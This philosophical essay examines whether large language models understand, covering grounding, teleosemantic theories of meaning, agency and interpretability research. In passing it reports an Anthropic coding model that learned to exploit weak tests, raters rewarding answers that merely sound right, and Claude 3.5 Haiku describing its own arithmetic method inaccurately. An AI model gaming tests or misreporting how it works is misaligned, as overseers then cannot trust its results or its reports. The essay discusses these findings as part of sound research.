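Sutton wants machines that never stop learning because he thinks today's language models have only learned to imitate people. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, thinks their training has taught them to understand what they read. The two disagree partly about training and partly about the word "understand", which covers several abilities that don't always occur together.

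### Four meanings of "understanding"

Understanding, in the least demanding sense, means using words to say something. When a teacher says "uranium", the word refers to a metal, but the same letters traced in sand by the wind would refer to nothing.

Someone can also understand a situation by having a model of it, which lets them keep track of how things stand and work out what would happen if something changed. A person who hears that a cup fell off a shelf knows, without being told, that the shelf has one fewer cup.

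Understanding why something is true requires more than knowing that it is true. A pupil who has memorised that 7 × 23 is 161 knows a fact, but one who can work it out by adding 7 × 20 and 7 × 3 also sees why it is true. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) treat understanding as a grasp of connections, with three levels. A system first connects many descriptions of one thing under a single concept, then connects concepts into facts, and at the highest level finds a principle that unifies the facts.

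Finally, understanding can mean conscious comprehension, the experience of words making sense. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rule book. He follows the rules so well that people outside think a Chinese speaker wrote his answers, but he doesn't understand a word. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

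A child who has heard of uranium on the news can refer to it without knowing why it is radioactive, and a chess program can keep perfect track of a board without using any words. Evidence that a machine understands in one of these senses may therefore not be evidence that it understands in the others.

### Two arguments from the way people learn

The optimistic argument from the comparison with human learning can be written like this:

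1. People come to understand things by guessing and being corrected.
2. Language models learn by guessing and being corrected.
3. Anything that learns by guessing and being corrected comes to understand what it learns.
4. Therefore language models understand.

The pessimistic argument has the same form:

1. People come to understand things by acting in the world and dealing with other people.
2. Language models do not learn in this way.
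3. Nothing can understand unless it learns in this way.
4. Therefore language models do not understand.

Both arguments need their third line, which people who use them usually leave out. The optimistic version's second line is also doubtful, because the model never tries out a guess during pretraining.

The third line of the optimistic argument is false as it stands. Gradient descent can fit a straight line through points on a graph, and nobody thinks the fitted line understands anything. The claim also fails for people. In Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield's experiment, some people learned a rule while others memorised answers, even though they all received the same kind of correction. A defender could limit the premise to learners that acquire something sufficiently general, but then the evidence for understanding would be the generality of what they learned, which one would have to test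 directly.

The pessimistic third line has the opposite problem, because people can understand things without the experience that usually teaches them. In 2021 Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues asked people who had been blind from birth why objects have the colours they do. Their explanations were much like those of sighted people, even though they could only have learned about colour from what others said. The study shows that we can't assume a kind of experience is necessary for understanding just because most people have it. It doesn't show that words alone are enough, because the blind participants also had their other senses and a lifetime of conversation.

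Both arguments also have a weaker form, which treats the way a system learned as evidence rather than proof. If two learners are alike in many ways, that is some reason to expect similar results. Even if Rothschild is right that one gradual, error-driven mechanism accounts for much of both kinds of learning, this is weak evidence. AlphaZero and KataGo were trained in similar ways, yet AlphaZero came up with chess ideas that grandmasters could use, while KataGo learned a mistake about captured stones that amateurs could exploit.

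### Whether good prediction requires understanding

In a 2023 interview with the American television programme *60 Minutes*, Hinton accepted that language models are trained to predict the next word, but said that a system has to understand a sentence to predict its next word really well. This argument doesn't depend on any likeness to people. He had given GPT-4 a puzzle about a house with white, blue and yellow rooms. Yellow paint fades to white within a year, and the owner wants every room to be white in two years. GPT-4 advised repainting the blue rooms.

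*Aren't AIs only able to parrot back what humans say?*, from the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the same case with a medical report. The report describes a patient who has become confused and started to tremble, and the model has to predict the word that comes after "the level of ammonia in the blood was found to be". It gives "elevated" a probability of 70 per cent and "normal" 20 per cent. The actual word is "normal", so training adjusts the model to make that word more likely. The doctor only had to write down the test result, while the model had to predict it, which is harder.

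This is a good answer to Sutton's claim that language models can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. When someone reports what happened, predicting the report means predicting the event, unless the person is mistaken or lying. In that case, the best prediction is the false statement.

Some invented figures illustrate how strongly training might push a model to learn medicine. Suppose that half of such reports concern patients with liver disease, and that ammonia is elevated in 95 per cent of them and 45 per cent of the others. A model that uses only the overall rate, 70 per cent, to predict the word "elevated" will have an average error of 0.61, using the pretraining measure of −ln p. Taking liver disease into account reduces the error to 0.44, so training favours a model that does so. But if reports on these patients always use the word "cirrhosis", the model can get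 the whole improvement by associating that word with "elevated". It needs something more like medical knowledge when a report mentions yellow skin and a swollen abdomen but doesn't name the disease.

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, give a general reason why training might favour such inferences. People can describe one situation in a huge number of ways, so a model with limited space does better to work out the situation and predict from that than to store each description separately. Coelho Mollo and Millière expect this to happen only in some domains, because most text doesn't follow rules as strict as those of a game.

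In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) defend part of Hinton's argument by identifying what they call the redescription fallacy. People commit this fallacy when they infer that a model trained to predict tokens does nothing else, and so can't reason. They confuse the goal that shaped the system with how it works. The same reasoning would imply that animals can't see, because natural selection favours only reproduction.

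The best reply to Hinton is that training corrects a misunderstanding only if it causes errors in predicting the training data. For example, GPT-4 has trouble reversing facts about celebrities, because predicting a parent's name from the child's doesn't test whether the model can predict the child's name from the parent's. A model can therefore predict ordinary text very well and still have gaps that a person with the same knowledge would not have. Hinton's argument gives a reason to expect a model of the world wherever the text depends on one, but his claim that the system "has to understand" is too strong.

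### Whether text is the wrong place to learn

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that no amount of text can teach a system what words mean. In their example, two people on separate islands send each other messages by telegraph. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns which signals tend to follow which, and then cuts the cable and answers in place of one of them. The octopus has never seen a coconut, so according to Bender and Koller it doesn't know what "coconut" means.

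Bender and Koller predicted that the octopus in their thought experiment would give itself away when asked how to build a coconut catapult, and they showed that GPT-2 wrote nonsense in reply to a similar request for help. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that later models often answer such questions plausibly, so they consider a version in which the islanders never notice that the octopus is answering. The prediction has failed, but the argument doesn't depend on it, because an octopus could give perfect answers and still not be referring to coconuts.

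The psychologist Stevan Harnad raised the problem in 1990 using the example of a person who tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese. The dictionary defines each word with other words the person doesn't understand. Harnad proposed connecting words to sensory images, but Coelho Mollo and Millière object that this leaves the problem unsolved, because an image of a dog is another representation, and one still has to explain why it represents a dog.

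One answer is that patterns in text carry information about the world because people wrote the text after seeing, measuring and doing things. Most people have never been near enriched uranium and know of it only through what others have said or written, yet their word "uranium" refers to uranium. A language model is in a similar position, though it depends on other people's reports for everything.

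This does not fully answer Bender and Koller, who define meaning as the link between words and what a speaker intends to communicate. A person who repeats "uranium" after hearing it on the news intends to talk about whatever the newsreader was talking about. Text can carry information about uranium without giving a model that intention, so the dispute depends partly on whether language models have goals.

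Sutton told Patel that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, and that predicting the next token is not a goal because it changes nothing in the world. Without a goal, he argued, "There's no right thing to say", so a language model can't find out during a conversation whether it said the right thing. He also said that a model doesn't really predict the reply it will get, because an unexpected reply doesn't change the model.

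Patel answered that models do change course within a prompt, for instance when an approach to a mathematics problem isn't working. The models that worked out the rules of ARC-AGI-3 games did this at length, so Sutton's claim holds only if learning requires a change in the weights. Sutton granted that models can have the goal of finding a proof, but he set mathematics aside because a proof follows from assumptions, whereas a learner has to find out by experience what happens in the physical world. His concession means that RL can supply the goal he finds missing in pretraining, at least in some subjects.

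The psychologist Alison Gopnik accepts that language models are useful but thinks it is a mistake to ask how intelligent they are. In a 2025 article in *Science*, she, Henry Farrell and colleagues compared the models to writing, print and libraries, "cultural technologies" for passing on what other people know, and nobody asks whether a library understands its books. The John Templeton Foundation reports that Gopnik rejects the popular picture of AI as a golem, a clay figure that comes to life and escapes control. She prefers the folk tale of stone soup, in which visitors claim to make soup from stones while the villagers supply all the ingredients. The algorithms are the stones, and the text and ratings that people provide are the ingredients.

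Gopnik's evidence comes from tasks that require discovery. Wladawsky-Berger (2023) describes an experiment in which her group showed four-year-olds on-screen machines that lit up only for certain combinations of blocks. Such small, new problems come naturally to children, but her group reported that the models of the time did badly on them. In another study by the group, people and models had to choose a tool for drawing a circle without a compass. The choices included a ruler, which is associated with compasses, and a teapot with a round base. Children chose the teapot more often than the models did.

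Those results are old. Models now find the rules of new games by trying things out, and an Anthropic model found a counterexample for the invariant subspace problem that was not in any library. The model built it from mathematics that people supplied, as Gopnik could object, but mathematicians also learn from books and teachers. Her comparison still describes well where a model's knowledge comes from, but it is a much less convincing reason to think that the model can't understand what it does with that knowledge.

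### How feedback could give an internal state its meaning

Some philosophers think that how a system learned matters, even if it didn't learn the way humans do. They want to explain how anything inside a brain or machine can be about something outside it, and how it can be wrong.

Fred Dretske's explanation starts from correlation. In an example that Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, uses to explain it, a bird learns to eat red pellets:

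1. When red pellets are in view, the bird's visual system enters a particular state.
2. The bird learns to peck when it is in that state.
3. It learns this partly because the state goes with red pellets, so that pecking brings food.

After that, the state's function is to indicate red pellets, which for Dretske means that it represents them. If a red button puts the bird in the same state, the bird has made a mistake, even if nobody notices. Before the learning, the state was only correlated with red things, so it couldn't be mistaken.

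Ruth Millikan bases her account of meaning on biological function. A heart pumps blood and makes a noise, but only the pumping helped earlier animals survive, so pumping is its function. To find out what a signal means, she asks what had to be true for the animal's use of it to succeed. A frog snaps its tongue at small dark moving things. Snapping helped its ancestors only when the thing was food, so the signal that triggers the snap means food, and a frog that snaps at a lead pellet has misrepresented the pellet as food.

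Nicholas Shea extends this approach to learning within a single lifetime. In his account, both natural selection and learning from feedback can preserve a feature because of what it achieves. An internal state represents something if it carries information about that thing and the system uses the information to achieve those results reliably in varied circumstances. Feedback thus both improves behaviour and determines what counts as an error.

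Coelho Mollo and Millière apply two requirements from these theories to language models. A state inside the model must carry information about something in the world, and training must have kept the state because it carries that information. The text a model is trained on meets the first requirement by linking the model indirectly to the world. For the second, their main evidence is training on human preferences. If people reward true answers, training preserves the states that help the model produce them. Those states then have the function of tracking facts, even in a model that often gets the facts wrong. Similarly, a prey animal's reaction represents a predator even though the animal frequently reacts when no predator is there.

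Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more cautiously that pretraining can also do this. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer called Othello-GPT to predict the next move in written records of the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. Neel Nanda and colleagues then found patterns of activity in the model that recorded whether each square was empty, held one of the current player's pieces or held one of the opponent's. When they changed the pattern for a square, the model predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that training kept these patterns because they track the board.

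One could object that the patterns only summarise the earlier moves, which are in the model's prompt. A program had generated most of the games at random, so those games had no physical board to track. A board position can exist without a physical board, but it is hard to separate tracking the world from tracking the text when the text determines everything about that world.

The theory's account of error also has the strange consequence that two models with identical parameters can differ in whether their states represent anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine "Swamp LLM", an untrained model whose random starting parameters happen to match those of a fully trained one. It would give the same answers as the trained model to every question, but they say its states would represent nothing, because no training had given them a function.

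In a later post of the same title on the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière stress that a system can have meaningful states without having a mind or understanding language. One reader objected that a thermometer also correlates with temperature and understands nothing. They would agree about the thermometer, and in the paper they make the same point about neurons that represent edges without understanding them. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what their conclusion is worth if it isn't evidence of understanding. The conclusion would still answer the charge that a model's words refer to nothing, but it leaves open whether the model knows why anything is so or comprehends it consciously. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, rejects even this limited conclusion, holding that only living organisms, to which things in the world matter, can achieve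 grounding.

### Whether each stage of training would count

If feedback determines what a model's internal states mean, the kind of feedback the model received should matter. Pretraining reinforces states that help predict text. A state can acquire the function of tracking ammonia levels or board positions where these determine the next word, but otherwise it can only track what people tend to write.

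Raters in RLHF may be asked to prefer true answers, which seems to connect training to the world more directly, but a rater who doesn't know the truth will reward an answer that sounds right. Training then preserves whatever helps the model predict the rater's approval. When truth and approval nearly always coincide, it is hard to tell from the theory which of them the state represents, much as philosophers have argued over whether the frog's signal means food or a small dark thing. Millikan would ask which one explains the reward, and here approval does. That makes RLHF weaker evidence for Coelho Mollo and Millière's conclusion than they suggest, at least on questions that raters can't check.

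RLVR replaces the rater with a checker, but a similar problem remains because the checker rewards any answer it accepts, even a wrong one. Wang and colleagues' model learned a slightly wrong answer because that answer was in its key. The model in Anthropic's coding experiment learned to exploit weak tests, so the feedback gave its states the function of tracking flaws in the tests. When the checker is sound, though, the feedback depends on whether a proof is valid or a program works, not on what anyone believes.

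Butlin finds a larger difference between these stages, in whether they give the system goals. He argues that Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet. AlexNet, a network that learned in 2012 to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, has patterns of activity that correlate with pandas and learned to use them to label photographs, but it doesn't pursue anything. Its label for one photograph has no effect on which photograph comes next.

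By contrast, DQN, the network that learned Atari games, could learn to make moves that earned no points themselves but were needed to reach places where points were available, because its learning algorithm passed credit back to those moves. Butlin says that a system is an agent if it learned to produce outputs because of what they make possible later. He thinks such a system has goals in a minimal sense that doesn't require plans or feelings. *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (Butlin, 2023) adds that reinforcement learning systems that search ahead with a model of their environment may even act for reasons.

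On Butlin's account, a base model isn't an agent. When it writes, each word it produces becomes part of its input, but this never happened during pretraining, so it couldn't have learned to choose words for their later effects. Anthropic has found that Claude sometimes plans several words ahead. Butlin had allowed for this possibility and argued that looking ahead only to predict the next word better would still not be agency.

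His test gives a less obvious result for RLHF and RLVR. If a whole answer counts as one action, the model receives a question, acts once and gets a score, and nothing it does affects the next question. Butlin says systems for solving such one-step problems are generally not agents. But if each token counts as an action, earlier tokens affect what the model can write later, and training credits them with the final result. This resembles Monte Carlo control, a simple method that credits each action with all the reward that follows, and Butlin accepts that it produces agents. The second description seems better, since models learn to write steps that are useful only for what comes after them. The case for agency is even clearer when a model uses tools over many turns and its environment responds to each action.

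Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that some "language agents", which combine a language model with other software, have beliefs and desires. In an abstract on PhilPeople, Butlin replies that it isn't obvious these systems are agents, because they choose their outputs by querying a language model.

Butlin also holds that a system trained only to copy an agent's behaviour is not an agent, even if it behaves identically. DeepSeek made smaller models by training them to imitate R1's answers. On this view, if R1 has goals because of its RL, the smaller models got none from imitating it, however similar their answers are. Some people will take this as evidence that the theory is wrong.

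### Looking at what the system has become

One way to avoid such results is to ignore how a system learned and ask what it can do now. In 1950 Alan Turing proposed judging machines by whether they could pass for a person in a written conversation. The philosopher Ned Block later objected with an imaginary machine, since called Blockhead, that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation of a certain length. It would pass the test by looking up answers. So most people who ignore how a system learned also want to know what happens inside it.

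Millière and Buckner point out that language models are not literally Blockheads, because they can store only a limited amount and they produce text that was not in their training data. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out which internal processes produce a model's answers instead. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) likewise accepts the grounding problem but argues that the debate is incomplete without an account of how training organises a model internally.

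Beckmann and Queloz describe a 2024 finding by Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic, who identified a pattern of activity in Claude 3 Sonnet linked to the Golden Gate Bridge. It appeared when a text mentioned the bridge, in several languages, and when the model saw a picture of it. The pattern was strongest only for that bridge, so it didn't simply stand for bridges or landmarks. When the researchers fixed the pattern at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model said it was the Golden Gate Bridge. The pattern therefore affects what the model says, as one would expect of something that works like a concept.

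Another finding bears on the two arguments from analogy. Small networks trained on clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 can equal 2, sometimes memorise their training examples and fail on all others for a long time. Then, with no change in the training method, they suddenly begin to solve new examples. Researchers call this "grokking". Nanda and colleagues examined such a network in 2023 and found that it had learned to treat numbers as positions on circles and to add them by rotation. Beckmann and Queloz count this as the highest of their levels of understanding, in which a principle replaces a list of facts. The network learned by the same kind of correction before and after the change, so nobody could have determined from the way it learned whether it had memorised the examples or found the principle.

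Looking inside a model can also show that its own account of its method is wrong. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the total at about 92. Another used the final digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the total ends in 5. Together these gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, its reply described adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

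The explanation correctly described how schools teach addition, which would have appeared many times in the model's training text. In pretraining, the model had learned one way of adding and, separately, a way of describing addition. Its explanation is therefore much weaker evidence of how it worked than the same explanation would normally be from a pupil. But the network's actual method was not memorisation, so giving a false account of that method doesn't show that it had no grasp of addition.

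People who think history fixes meaning can still ask what makes any of these states correct or incorrect. Claude seems to have misapplied a concept when it claimed to be a bridge. Coelho Mollo and Millière can explain this by saying that training had given the pattern the function of tracking the bridge. Someone who ignores history needs another standard of correctness. Beckmann and Queloz mention one proposal, that a system's use of a concept can be wrong simply because other people are in a position to judge it. That standard could apply to Swamp LLM as soon as somebody talked to it, but it would come from outside the model, which Harnad wanted to avoid.

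This dispute hardly matters if understanding means having a model of the world or grasping why something is so. A doctor who wanted to know whether Swamp LLM could reason about ammonia would learn more from its answers to new cases and its internal workings than from its past. Beckmann and Queloz warn against expecting a single verdict, because a model can use both a general principle and a crude shortcut on the same task. These findings have little bearing on conscious comprehension, which neither Searle's critics nor his supporters know how to detect from a network's activity.

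### Reading too much in and asking too much

Taking Claude's explanation of addition as a report of what it did is anthropomorphism, the attribution of human traits to things that may not have them. Fluent language makes this hard to resist because, until recently, only people could explain their reasoning in sentences. Millière and Buckner add that success on a test can also mislead, because a system can answer correctly by having seen the question before or by relying on a superficial pattern.

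The opposite error is to hold machines to a standard that people don't meet. Buckner calls a common form of it "anthropofabulation", which means judging animals or machines against an exaggerated picture of human thought. For example, people also give false accounts of their own reasoning, so it would be a mistake to conclude that Claude can't understand addition just because it gave a false account of its method. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Forty per cent chose the pair on the far right and only 12 per cent the one on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied it when asked.

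Critics also take a model's failure after a small change in wording as a sign of mere pattern matching. In 1981 Thomas Erickson and Mark Mattson asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Many answered "two", although they knew the ark was Noah's. Most psychologists would say these people had read carelessly, and would not doubt that they understood the story.

Applying the same standard to people and machines doesn't always favour the machine. Someone who answers "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark will usually see the mistake when asked who built it. GPT-4's failure to name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is harder to excuse, because people would also wonder what a person had understood if that person knew she was Tom Cruise's mother but couldn't name her son.
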